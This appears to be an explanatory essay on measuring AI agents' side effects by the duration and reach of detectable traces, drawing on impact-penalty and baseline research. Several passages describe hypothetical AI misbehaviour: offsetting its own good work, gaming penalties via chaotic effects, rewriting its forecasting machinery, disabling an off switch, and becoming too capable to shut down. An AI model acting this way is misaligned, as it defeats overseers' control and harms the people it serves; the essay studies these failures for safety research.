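# How long and how far an AI action's effects stay detectable, and whether that measures risk

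## Measuring an action by the traces it leaves

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to edit files, run code, send messages or spend money. Each use of a tool leaves the world slightly different from how it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Some of these differences vanish within seconds, while others last for years and appear in places the agent never touched directly. For about a decade, a small field within AI safety has looked for ways to measure how much an agent changes the world, so that developers can train agents to change less or decide which actions need a person's approval. One candidate measure is how long after an action, and how far from it, somebody could still tell that the agent had acted. Detectability differs from harm, and how closely the two are related is an open question.

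### From answers to actions

There is no consensus on what counts as an agent, according to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for companies from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a usage study by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives a workable definition of an agent as an AI system whose tools let it take actions, such as running code, calling other programs or messaging other agents. A chatbot only returns text, so its answer can do damage only after a person reads it and acts on it. Stein's *How are AI agents used?* (2026) illustrates the difference with pairs of tasks. A language model drafts a letter or recommends a share, while an agent sends the letter or makes the trade, often with little human oversight.

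*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a mathematical scheme for pricing the risk of agents' actions, lists financial ledgers, databases, messages to third parties, legal commitments, security permissions and live production systems among the things an agent can change. An agent's actions also affect people's decisions. For example, a customer who receives a wrong invoice may pay it, dispute it or leave. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses a similar scope in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which asks industry for advice on securing agents. The request covers systems that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself" and excludes chatbots that do not act autonomously.

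Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software, and found that tools which modify something rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, so these figures measure what people installed, not what their agents did. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. But a Claude model made those judgements, and it judged each call separately, so it would have missed a series of harmless-looking steps that together did something lasting.

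### Penalising change instead of listing harms

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) explains why a list of forbidden actions meant to keep an agent safe can never be finished. A very powerful agent with the goal of filtering spam could succeed completely by shutting down the internet. Its designers could add a rule against that, then rules against killing people, imprisoning them or making them unhappy, but each gain in the agent's power would let it do new things that no rule mentions.

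Arbital's *Low impact*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, argues that the words "bad" and "important" in any such list also depend on human values, which are complicated and hard to write down. It proposes teaching the agent to have fewer side effects of any kind, which may be simpler to learn. In its example, the Sorcerer's Apprentice, the brooms keep filling a cauldron that is already full. A low-impact agent would fill the cauldron while affecting as little else as it could. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) adds that people who disagree about whether an event was good often agree about whether it was big. Its example is that Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful.

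Measuring impact this way still requires some value judgment. Naiff and Goel retell a thought experiment by Armstrong in which an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that the planets' orbits will shift within a billion years as a result. If impact means the amount of mass that moves, killing every human being is trivial by comparison. Somebody therefore has to choose which changes to count, even if nobody has to say which of them are bad.

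Most proposals share a general form, which Armstrong and Levinstein write as

U = u − μR

Here u is the agent's score on its task, and R is the impact penalty, which grows with how much the agent changes the world. The weight μ (mu) sets how much impact matters compared with the task, and the agent tries to maximise U. Computing R requires a baseline, a course of events to compare with the actual one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) reports that most of the literature uses the case in which the agent takes no action. Armstrong and Levinstein cap u but not R, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh unlimited impact.

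In an invented example, a thorough repair of a computer system scores u = 0.9 but changes a great deal, so R = 5. A modest repair scores u = 0.8 with R = 1, and doing nothing scores zero on both. With the weight μ at 0.01, the thorough repair scores higher overall, 0.85 to 0.79. With μ at 0.1, the modest repair scores higher, 0.7 to 0.4. With μ at 1, both repairs score below zero, so the agent does nothing.

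Nobody knows the right value for the weight μ beforehand. Designers could set it so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe, because the agent might go straight from useless to dangerous, with no range of μ in which it is useful and harmless.

Penalties that work can also make agents somewhat less helpful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes an experiment with language-model agents that do each other favours, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm among the experiment's "trap" favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the overall rate of granting favours fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. That penalty targeted one harm the experimenters had named in advance. A penalty on change in general would also discourage useful changes, so it would probably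 reduce helpfulness more.

### Before, during and after

Developers can use a measure of impact at three points. In training, they subtract a penalty for impact from the agent's reward, so the agent learns to avoid it. Much of the early research was intended for this use. According to the short history in *HarvestBench* (2026), a test of whether agents will give something up to avoid killing animals, Amodei and colleagues named side effects as an open safety problem in 2016, Leike and colleagues built small grid worlds for studying them in 2017, and Krakovna, Turner and their colleagues introduced penalties in 2019 and 2020.

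The same arithmetic can be used to check an action just before the agent takes it. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, score each action an agent proposes and subtract a weighted penalty for how far it departs from a cautious default. They raise the weight after a bad outcome and lower it after a good one, so nobody has to guess μ in advance, provided that somebody can recognise a bad outcome. An impact measure can also be used to decide when to ask a person. Arbital suggests, as a fallback, sorting a plan's expected impacts by size and asking the operators about the large ones.

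An investigator who reviews an action afterwards can look at what changed and has less to predict. The review comes too late for irreversible changes, but its findings can still improve what the agent does next. In the favours experiment, the researchers also tried an automatic check that reported downstream errors. The better version of the check reduced the rate of harm to 20.7%, and the agents granted 87% of favours, more than before. In that experiment, information about the effects of earlier actions helped more than the penalty had.

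### Duration, reach and the observer

An effect is a difference between what happened after an action and what would have happened without it. By that definition, effects never quite end. Arbital gives the example of a thumb twitch, whose gravitational ripples eventually produce infinitesimal forces on atoms at the other side of the galaxy. If an agent counted every such disturbance, all its possible actions would have the same maximal impact, and a penalty on impact would no longer steer it. Eventually, though, no one can detect an action's effects. A usable measure therefore has to specify the observer (the person or instrument looking for the effect), what that observer can see, and how much data it has.

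An action's footprint is all the effects that this observer could detect, over time and across places, systems and people. Its duration is how long after the action those effects stay detectable. Its reach is how far from the point of action they are detectable, measured in systems, organisations, people or kilometres. Duration and reach can vary independently. A faulty update that slows thousands of websites for a minute has a wide reach and a short duration. A line in an archive that nobody opens may last for decades and reach no one. Both measures also depend on the observer, since customers may never notice a change that a company's engineers can see on a graph within minutes.

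The footprint includes the effects that people wanted. Arbital points out that if someone tells an agent to paint every car pink, the owners ought to notice. If a repair still works in five years, that is a good outcome, but a measure that treats all duration as risk will count it against the repair.

The two main alternatives to duration and reach are reversibility and attainable utility. Reversibility concerns whether someone can restore an earlier state, who could do it, and what it would take. Relative reachability turns this into a penalty by counting the states that an action has made harder to reach. Attainable utility is how well the agent could achieve a set of other goals. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises an action by how much it changes that ability.

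### Four actions on a slow report

Suppose a company's weekly report on orders has become slow to load, and a manager asks an agent to fix it. The agent (a) changes a setting on the database server so that the report can use more memory, (b) merges new code into the program that builds the report, (c) emails a spreadsheet of the figures to 40 customers, and (d) creates an access token, a kind of password for software, that it never needs.

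The server setting stays in force until someone changes it back or replaces the server. Engineers who monitor memory could spot it within minutes, and a change log, if the company keeps one, would show it long afterwards. The setting also affects the programs that share the server. If one of them runs short of memory, staff in another department may notice that something is wrong without knowing why, but few of the effects extend outside the company.

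Merging puts the new code into the shared version that all the programmers work from, where it may run for years. Colleagues will write code that relies on it, so it can still have effects after someone deletes it, and the version history normally keeps a copy. The effects reach every team that uses the report or borrows from the program. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which sorts agents' actions into twelve classes by how hard they are to undo and how extensive their consequences are, rates merging code as "semi-reversible".

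The email immediately reaches 40 mailboxes that the company does not control. Copies can sit there for years, and any recipient can forward one. What the customers have learned, perhaps a price that the company gives to somebody else, may last longest, because deleting every copy does not undo the disclosure. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) grades agents' actions on a five-level scale of reversibility. It puts the deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in the worst class, even where the sender can delete the stored message.

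The token leaves the faintest trace of the four. It adds one entry to a list of credentials on one system and has no influence on anybody's work. It lasts until it expires or somebody cancels it, and some tokens never expire. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) uses the term "authority persistence" for credentials or permissions that remain after the interaction for which the agent got them. If a thief finds the token, its reach grows from that one system to everything it gives access to.

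### No accepted standard

The company has no accepted standard for grading these actions by duration and reach, though existing frameworks supply parts of one. IMDA lists the scope of an agent's actions, its access to outside systems and the reversibility of what it does among the factors that affect the impact of a failure. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tests agents by varying six properties of a risky situation, including scale (the number of distinct entities the action directly touches), how extensively other systems or people depend on the affected component, and reversibility. Both lists include something like reach but not duration. In the United States, NIST has launched an initiative on standards for agents and has asked industry how far it has got in practice with undoing an agent's unwanted actions.

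The nearest early statement of the idea is in Armstrong and Levinstein's paper, dated 2015 and posted to the preprint server arXiv in 2017. They imagine an inhabitant of nineteenth-century London of whom no record remains. If we cannot tell today, with all the evidence we have, whether that person existed, then the person very probably had little impact. They also give formulas for how much information about the future an ideal reasoner would need to tell whether an AI had ever run. In an undated forum post, *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong describes the same test as coming back after 50 years and looking for any evidence that a certain Mr. Y ever lived.

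According to Arbital, critics rejected most of Armstrong's preliminary suggestions for measuring impact, but the suggestions were still progress. The undetectability test also uses the wrong units for the company with the slow report. The manager wants to know about one email, measured in days and mailboxes, but the test covers an AI's whole existence and counts pieces of evidence.

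## Defining how long and how far an effect is detectable

Armstrong and Levinstein formalize the example of the forgotten Londoner by writing X for the event that the AI starts up and ¬X for the event that it never does. They then take a slice of the future, such as everything the AI could physically have influenced by a date 50 years later, and require every event in it to be equally likely under X and ¬X. If this holds, nobody at that date could tell from the evidence whether the AI had ever run.

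The Londoner example needs some care, as noted in a footnote to the paper. Nobody today can tell whether there was a serial killer called Jack the Ripper who had exactly 100,000 hairs on his head at midnight on 1 January 1888, but the murders still matter. Adding enough trivial detail to a description makes anyone undetectable, so the observer needs a simple question, such as whether the AI ran.

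### How much evidence gives an AI away

Exact equality may be out of reach. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that a reasoner with unlimited computing power and access to the whole slice might always detect the AI, however little it did. They therefore measure how much of the slice this ideal reasoner would need. It receives a random share ρ (rho) of all the data and compares how probable that sample is under X and under ¬X:

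R = the smallest ρ at which the expected value of P(sample | X) / P(sample | ¬X), or of the same ratio upside down, exceeds 10

If R is 0.2, a fifth of the evidence is enough to favour one answer by more than 10 to 1. Those who proposed the figure of 10 concede that it is somewhat arbitrary. Since no ideal reasoner exists, the AI has to estimate what one would conclude.

But R gets smaller as an action leaves more traces, which is the wrong direction for a penalty. Suppose an action leaves k traces in the slice, each trace turns up in the sample with probability ρ, and each one that turns up doubles the odds that the AI ran. The expected ratio is then (1 + ρ)^k. With 40 traces, the ratio passes 10 when ρ is about 0.06, and with 4,000 traces, when ρ is about 0.0006, so the reasoner needs less evidence when there are more traces. If a designer put this R directly into U = u − μR, the AI would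 score better by leaving more traces.

The designer has to invert R first, and there are several ways to do it. The simplest, 1 − R, gives 0.94 for 40 traces and 0.9994 for 4,000, which hardly separates them. It also never exceeds 1, while Armstrong and Levinstein want a penalty with no upper limit. The fraction 1/R gives about 17 and 1,700, but its denominator can come very close to zero. Arbital recalls a proposed penalty of that shape on a whiteboard, at which the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky could only wave his hands and make an "Aaaaaaaaaaa" sound. An agent with such a penalty would spend all its effort on making tiny probabilities of enormous penalties even tinier. The logarithm of 1/R, here 2.8 and 7.5, grows more gently. (If even the whole slice is not enough to detect the AI, no ρ qualifies and the penalty should be zero.)

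All these versions still count evidence at a fixed date. But the engineers at the company with the slow report have a certain amount of data, and they need to know the last date on which an effect will show up in it.

### The best guesser's advantage

Statisticians have a measure of how different two probability distributions are. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture Notes 27*, from a statistics course, introduce it with a game. Someone tosses a fair coin, then draws an observation from distribution P if it lands heads or distribution Q if it lands tails. A player sees only the observation and guesses how the coin landed. For an agent's action, P is the distribution of what an observer might see after the action, and Q is the distribution of what the same observer might see without it.

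The player can do no better than choose a set A of observations and answer "the agent acted" whenever the observation falls in A. The chance of a right answer is then

½P(A) + ½(1 − Q(A)) = ½(1 + P(A) − Q(A))

The best player chooses the A that maximizes P(A) − Q(A). This maximum is the total variation distance, or TV. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. The best player is right with probability ½(1 + TV) and wrong with probability ½(1 − TV), so TV is the difference between these two probabilities.

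Suppose the company's report loads within five seconds on 90% of mornings after the agent's repair, but would have done so on only 30% without it. For someone who checks on one morning and sees only whether the report was fast, the TV is 0.6. That person can correctly guess whether the agent made the repair 80% of the time.

A common alternative is relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Armstrong and Levinstein found that it would not work for comparing worlds with and without the AI, because it becomes infinite when something is certain in one case and impossible in the other. This is common with agents. If only the agent could have written a certain line in a log, relative entropy can be infinite even if the line doesn't matter, whereas TV is never more than 1.

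With this distance, duration and reach get definitions that an engineer could use. Let D(t, x) be the TV between what a stated observer would see at time t and place x after the action, and what that observer would see there without it. Choose a threshold ε (epsilon) between 0 and 1. Then:

- Duration is the time from the action to the last t at which D(t, x) exceeds ε at any of the places the observer watches.
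- Reach is the distance to the farthest x at which D(t, x) exceeds ε at any time.

The distance measure comes from statistics and the idea of undetectability from Armstrong and Levinstein, but combining them this way is an illustration. The meaning of "without the action" depends on the baseline, which the definitions don't specify. "Farthest" also needs a unit. If the places have no natural order, as with 40 customers' mailboxes, an engineer can count those where the statistical distance exceeds ε.

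### One server or a hundred

Suppose the agent, while investigating the slow report, clears a cache, a store of ready-made results that a server keeps in memory. The server's memory use drops by 40 units. As the cache refills, the difference from an untouched server shrinks by 10% each day. Ordinary readings follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 10 units. The engineers treat a difference as detectable while it is more than 2 standard deviations, or 20 units.

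After t days, the difference is 40 × 0.9^t. It falls to 20 when 0.9^t = 0.5, so

t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 = 6.6 days

The rule of 2 standard deviations corresponds to an ε of about 0.68. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) notes in a proof that two bell curves of equal width cross exactly once, at the midpoint between their averages. The best player only has to check which side of the midpoint a reading falls on. When the averages are 20 units apart, the midpoint is one standard deviation from each, and the player is right 84% of the time, which gives this value of ε.

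If the agent clears the same cache on 100 servers whose readings vary independently, the average of the 100 readings shifts by the same 40 units, but its standard deviation is 10/√100 = 1 unit. The engineers can detect the effect until the difference falls to 2 units, which takes ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 = 28.4 days.

In general, let s be the initial shift, r the share that remains after each day, σ the standard deviation of one reading, n the number of servers, and k the number of standard deviations that detection requires. The effect is detectable while s × r^t > kσ/√n. Taking logarithms gives

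duration = ln(s√n / kσ) / (−ln r)

as long as the effect is detectable to begin with.

| What the engineers watch | Standard deviation | Duration if k = 2 | Duration if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server | 10 units | 6.6 days | 2.7 days |
| Average of 100 servers | 1 unit | 28.4 days | 24.6 days |
| Average of 10,000 servers | 0.1 units | 50.3 days | 46.4 days |

Because of the logarithm, a bigger initial effect or more data adds days to the duration, while slower fading multiplies it. Twice the initial shift, or four times as many servers, adds 6.6 days. If 99% of the difference remained each day instead of 90%, the effect would be detectable for 69 days with one server and 298 days with 100. An engineer who wants a better estimate of duration should therefore probably start by estimating r more accurately. Under the formula, enough independent servers would make the effect detectable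 on any later date, so a duration means little unless the amount of data is also given.

The 28.4-day figure assumes that the servers vary independently and that the agent's action shifted each one by the same 40 units. Servers in one building share customers, busy hours and software updates, so their readings tend to rise and fall together. If each pair of servers had a correlation of 0.1, the effect would be detectable in the average of 100 servers for only 17.1 days, and adding more servers could never extend that past 17.5. If the agent had cleared the cache on only one of the 100 servers, the average would shift by 0.4 units, too little to detect, though an engineer watching that server could still see the effect for 6.6 days. An engineer who did not know which server to watch would have more trouble finding the effect, since about five in every 100 untouched servers stray more than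 2 standard deviations from the average by chance.

Recording one server for longer can substitute for recording more servers. If the server's readings vary independently from day to day, an engineer could start recording as late as day 14, combine all the later readings with the most weight on the earliest, and still detect the effect at 2 standard deviations. So nobody can say how long the effect of clearing the cache lasted without specifying an observer.

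### Effects that vanish and return

In the server example, the difference only shrinks. More generally, the total variation distance never grows if the observer sees the whole state of the system and the system follows the same rules after the action as it would have followed without it.

The reason is the data processing inequality. *The matrix-vector complexity of Ax=b* (2026), a paper on numerical computation, explains that processing an observation can never make it easier to tell which of two distributions it came from. Tomorrow's state is today's state after one more day of the same rules, including any randomness in them. A player today could simulate that day and use tomorrow's best method on the result, so today's best player guesses at least as well as tomorrow's.

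Few observers see the whole state, however. Suppose the agent merges code that leaks one unit of memory a day. On a graph of memory use with a standard deviation of 10, nobody would notice the leak in the first week, but after 20 days it reaches the 2-standard-deviation threshold. The distance between the cases with and without the merge grows for weeks on the graph, but not for someone who can read the code, who could tell the two apart from the beginning.

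An effect can also disappear from view and come back. If an agent schedules an email that will send a spreadsheet to 40 customers in 30 days, the company's outgoing mail looks normal until the email goes out. *Signatures of non-Markovianity in classical single-time probability distributions* (Smirne, Stabile and Vacchini, 2012) studies a simple mathematical version of this. A system jumps back and forth between two sites, passing through two hidden stages before each jump. An observer who sees only the current site tries to tell where the system started.

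The distance between the two possible cases starts at 1. With two hidden stages, the paper's formulas give a distance that falls to zero after about 2.4 times the average length of a stage, when the system's position gives no clue to where it started. The distance then rises again, to about 0.04 after 3.1 average stage lengths, because the information survived in the hidden stage. Smirne and colleagues add up all such increases to measure the system's memory, and find that beyond three stages the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of hidden stages. *A classical appraisal of quantum definitions of non-Markovian dynamics* (2012) likewise treats any deviation from steady decline as evidence that a process has memory.

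A rebound of 0.04 is too small for any sensible threshold to register, but the scheduled email raises the distance from zero to nearly 1. Duration should therefore run to the last time the distance exceeds ε, not the first time it drops below ε. But nobody can be sure which time was the last without waiting forever, so in practice engineers also have to state how long they will keep looking. Under this definition, an effect visible for one hour today and one hour next year has a duration of a year, so it may help to report the total time above the threshold as well.

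### Every act changes the weather

So far we have compared distributions rather than two individual histories, one with the action and one without, because almost any two such histories end up different. Small differences in the atmosphere grow quickly, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described as the butterfly effect, so an agent that turns on a cooling fan changes next year's storms. Naiff and Goel imagine that somebody lifts a finger, which changes the weather slightly and leads a couple to conceive a child a few seconds later than they otherwise would have. A genetically different person is born, and history takes another course from then on.

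Armstrong and Levinstein give a smaller example, in which an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The breakfast changed who governs, but they argue that it should still count as low impact, because many minor events could have changed the result of such a close election. Impact, in this sense, depends on which changes somebody could have predicted beforehand.

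Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a single vote decides the election, and apricots raise the chance that this voter chooses Alice by 10 percentage points. Then the breakfast raises Alice's chance of winning by 1 in 100,000, which is also the total variation distance for an observer who sees only the winner. If the AI had instead stuffed the ballot boxes so that an even race became a certain win for Alice, the distance would have been 0.5, even though the two actions can have the same result in a single history.

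An impact measure that compares individual outcomes before averaging can penalize an agent for randomness it didn't cause. Naiff and Goel write one version of an impact measure as the expected difference between the features of the actual world and those of the baseline world. If a designer applies this to a server the agent never touched and draws the two readings independently, readings with a standard deviation of 10 will differ by 11.3 units on average, so the agent gets a penalty of 11.3 despite having no effect. The total variation distance between the two distributions is correctly zero. Using the same random events in both simulations also fixes the problem for the server, but in a chaotic system this works only briefly, because the simulations soon diverge even with the same random events.

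### Choosing what to look at

The probability distributions over world states with and without the AI differ completely if the states are described in enough detail. A full description includes whether the AI is running, so no full description is possible under both distributions. At that level of detail, the total variation distance (TV) between them is 1 for every action, and it stays 1 for as long as the description records whether the AI acted.

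Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy is coarse-graining, which treats two worlds as the same when a chosen list of variables has the same values in both. Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They want millions or billions of such variables, so varied that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. Nobody would have to measure them all, because the AI would estimate how its actions affect them. The list must leave out anything that directly reveals the AI's presence, such as its own electricity consumption, but it could include the electricity consumption of a whole county.

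Armstrong and Levinstein then suggest using the largest difference in probability for any one combination of values as the penalty. This simple measure can miss enormous changes. Suppose that without the AI the world is equally likely to end up in any of a million combinations, and with it in any of a completely different million. The probability of each combination changes by only one in a million, so the penalty is one in a million. The total variation distance is 1, because it also compares sets of combinations. They do mention that "softer" versions of their maximum could work.

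The total variation distance has the opposite weakness. Small shifts in many variables add up, as they did for the 100 servers, so with a billion variables almost any action could have a distance close to 1. An engineer who wants to tell a small change from a large one would do better to measure a short list of variables, although this misses effects on anything outside the list. For the slow report, the list might include loading times, memory use on the shared servers, messages from customers and the list of active credentials.

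### When the weather is already different

Arbital's thumb-twitch objection is that a penalty already at its maximum cannot steer an agent. Arbital extends this objection to chaotic systems such as the weather. Any action will move the air molecules in the atmosphere, so the agent might as well move them somewhere useful. It could create a hurricane in a chosen area or destroy a target with lightning, for no greater penalty than flapping a butterfly's wings.

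Worse, the problem might not show up in testing. Arbital describes a hypothetical AI that starts with a simple picture of the world, in which most of its actions leave most things untouched. The penalty works as intended, and the AI chooses plans with few side effects. Later the AI learns enough physics to realise that everything it does affects everything else, and the penalty no longer affects which plans it chooses. By then the AI may be too capable for anyone to shut down.

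Counting only foreseeable effects, by comparing forecast distributions with and without the action, answers the hurricane objection well. If a city has a 1% chance of a hurricane in a given week, a butterfly leaves a forecaster's estimate at 1%. An agent that deliberately steers a storm towards the city raises the estimate to nearly 100%, so the distance between the two forecasts is about 0.99.

Arbital still raises a concern, because "foreseeable" describes what somebody knows and not the world. An agent might be allowed to release poison as long as it did not know who would be hurt. In a hypothetical city of a million people, 25 die on an average day, with a standard deviation of 5. A poison that kills ten more at random raises each resident's risk of dying that day by only 1 in 100,000, so a measure that checked one resident at a time would detect almost nothing. However, the number of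 deaths rises from about 25 to about 35, or 2 standard deviations, so someone who saw only the daily total could detect the poisoning 84% of the time. Not knowing who the victims will be therefore doesn't excuse the agent if the measure covers the whole population.

An agent that does not know the substance is poisonous is a harder case, because it foresees no deaths and so its penalty is zero. Armstrong and Levinstein's ideal reasoner is meant to help by making the agent estimate what a better-informed mind would predict, but the agent still makes that estimate itself. They list this among the known problems with their approach. The AI calculates the penalty with its own machinery for estimating probabilities, so if it rewrites that machinery, the penalty may change too. For an agent in a company, it would be safer to have a separate system make the forecast, though that system could also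 lack the relevant knowledge.

What counts as foreseeable also changes as forecasting improves. For more than half a century, meteorologists put the limit for detailed weather forecasts at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) used machine learning to adjust the starting conditions of forecasts for past weather, and the adjusted forecasts were useful to at least 33 days. The improvement was smaller when a different weather model used the same starting conditions. If forecasts of future weather improve in the same way, the same action's effects on the atmosphere will be foreseeable for longer, even though the atmosphere itself has not changed.

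### A causal range from climate research

The closest thing to a published formula for duration is the "forward causal influence range", the length of time for which the state of one variable goes on influencing another. Andreou and Chen, mathematicians who work on climate models, define it in *Bridging Prediction and Attribution* (2025). They build on a method from *Assimilative Causal Inference* (2025) for inferring causes from their effects.

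In one of their test cases, researchers cannot measure the strength of the jet stream, but they can measure large atmospheric waves and have equations for how the two interact. Measurements up to Monday give them an estimate of Monday's jet stream. If measurements of the waves on Tuesday and Wednesday improve that estimate, Monday's jet stream was still affecting the waves on those days. Once later measurements no longer improve the estimate, its influence has ended.

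To measure this, Andreou and Chen compare two estimates of the hidden cause at time t, one using all the measurements up to a final time T and the other using only those up to an earlier time T′. Their metric, δ(t, T′), is the relative entropy between the two estimates, or how much information is lost by stopping early. Relative entropy usually stays finite here because both estimate the same quantity from the same equations. The metric generally falls as T′ approaches T, and is zero when T′ equals T. For any threshold ε, the influence lasts until the last T′ at which δ exceeds ε, much like the definition of duration above.

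Andreou and Chen want to avoid an arbitrary threshold, so they calculate this length for every ε from zero up to the metric's maximum, M, and take the average. If δ never rises along the way, the average equals the area under its curve divided by M:

range = (1/M) × ∫ δ(t, T′) dT′, from T′ = t to T

If δ does rise somewhere, this shortcut gives too low a figure, but it is much quicker to compute.

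Averaging over thresholds removes the threshold from the measure, but it also removes the size of the effect and the amount of data. In the server example, relative entropy is the square of the shift divided by twice the variance, because the two bell curves have equal width. On the day the agent clears the cache, that is 8 for one server. It is 800 for 100 independent servers, because relative entropy adds up over independent readings, as explained in Carnegie Mellon University's notes. In both cases 81% of it remains after each day, since 0.9² = 0.81. Dividing the area under the curve of relative entropy over time by its initial height therefore gives 1/(−ln 0.81), or 4.7 days, in both cases. An initial shift of 0.04 units, which no engineer would notice, also gets 4.7 days.

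Andreou and Chen also warn that their method can give a long range to a cause with almost no influence. They advise reading the range together with the strength of the influence, or setting the range to zero when the strength is below a small number such as 0.00001. For a company, a fixed threshold seems better. It is arbitrary, but so is any decision about how sure an engineer has to be, and everyone can see what the threshold is.

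Their experiments show why an influence's duration should be measured separately from its strength. They tested the method on data generated by three small climate models. In a model of tipping points, where a system suddenly moves from one stable state to another, fast-changing weather influenced the slower climate variable strongly but very briefly. A background source of random variation had a weaker but much longer-lasting influence on the weather. In a version of that model where weather and climate changed at more similar speeds, the forward range peaked at time 82.5, shortly before an instability at around 85, so it gave some advance warning.

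Andreou and Chen's method would be hard to apply to AI agents, which they did not study. It requires equations for the whole system. They assume error-free measurements and leave mistakes in the equations to later research. They can also rely on the effects of a turbulent system's past fading over time. But a customer who has seen another customer's price may remember it for years, and nobody has equations for what that customer will do with the information.

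## Choosing what to compare the outcome with

The effects of the same repair can stay detectable for four days or several years, depending on the baseline, which is what would have happened without the repair. Suppose the agent speeds up the slow report on a Monday. If the manager had had no agent, a programmer would have made much the same repair by Friday, and after that an observer could hardly tell the two outcomes apart. If the manager had given the job to an agent that did nothing, and had kept waiting for it, the report might have stayed slow for years.

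Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began work.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be by now if the agent had done nothing from the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline keeps everything the agent did earlier and removes only its latest action.

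Armstrong and Levinstein use a variant of the inaction baseline in which the AI is never switched on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. They admit in a footnote that people would then probably try again. If they did, the AI would be running in both worlds, only a few minutes later in one of them, and almost anything it did would look harmless.

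### Sushi and a vase

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in small grid worlds, where a simple learning agent moves one square at a time. In one, called Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a diner while the agent walks to a goal square. The agent can reach the goal just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. When the penalty compared the world with its starting state, the agent took the dish to stop the diner from eating it, which would have been an irreversible change. With either inaction baseline, the agent left the dish alone, because the diner would have eaten it if the agent had done nothing.

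In another world, called Vase, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. With the inaction baseline, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so it counts as impact for as long as it stays intact. Undoing an effect in this way is called offsetting. Arbital gives a grimmer example, in which an AI cures cancer and then keeps the number of deaths worldwide each year the same as before.

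The table gives the results for a version of relative reachability that also penalises the agent for making states slower to reach.

| Test | What the agent should do | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Leave the diner's dish alone | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Vase | Keep the vase off the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Box | Push a box aside without jamming it in a corner | Passes | Passes | Passes |
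| Off switch | Leave its own off switch working | Passes | Fails | Not tested |

The researchers tried eight penalty weights for each combination and kept the best, so a badly chosen weight probably does not explain the failures. Some failures depend on the measure as well as the baseline. If the penalty counts only irreversible losses, the agent passes Vase even with the inaction baseline, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so creates no penalty to offset. Box tests the measure rather than the baseline. A cruder measure, which only considers whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, failed Box with all three baselines because it gave any push of the box the maximum penalty, so pushing the box into the corner was penalized no more than pushing it elsewhere.

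Both failures could also happen at the company with the slow report. In the week after the repair, customers place 300 new orders and a colleague renames a column in the database. A penalty measured from the starting state counts all of these changes as part of the agent's footprint, so an agent trained on it would score better if it locked everyone out of the database. With the inaction baseline, the agent gets no penalty for the orders, but it does get one each week that the report loads quickly. Once the manager has accepted the repair, the agent could improve its score by making the report slow again.

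### Effects that arrive later

Stepwise inaction removes the reason for offsetting because it penalizes the agent for each change only once, when the agent makes it. But its simplest form misses delayed effects. When the agent schedules the email 30 days ahead, the mail that goes out on the day of scheduling doesn't change. On day 30, the email would go out even if the agent did nothing that day, so the agent never receives a penalty for it.

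The usual remedy is to simulate the future twice, once with the latest action and once without it, with the agent doing nothing more in either case. Researchers call these simulations inaction rollouts. Comparing them at one future date misses whatever happens later, so Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences at all future steps, with weights that shrink over time. If the weight shrank by 10% a day, lasting effects that began with the email on day 30 would count for only 4% as much as the same effects starting today.

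Even with perfect simulations, the agent has no reason to prevent a harm it has already set in motion. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a forum post by Krakovna under a username, gives the example of a car that is heading toward a red light and a pedestrian and keeps rolling at a constant speed unless the agent brakes. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, and that penalty is the same whether or not it brakes later. By the time it reaches the light, hitting the pedestrian has become the default, and braking may bring an extra penalty as a departure from it. An agent that notices a confidential price in a spreadsheet it has scheduled to email is in the same position, since cancelling the email would bring a second penalty. It also has no reason to cancel the access token it never needed.

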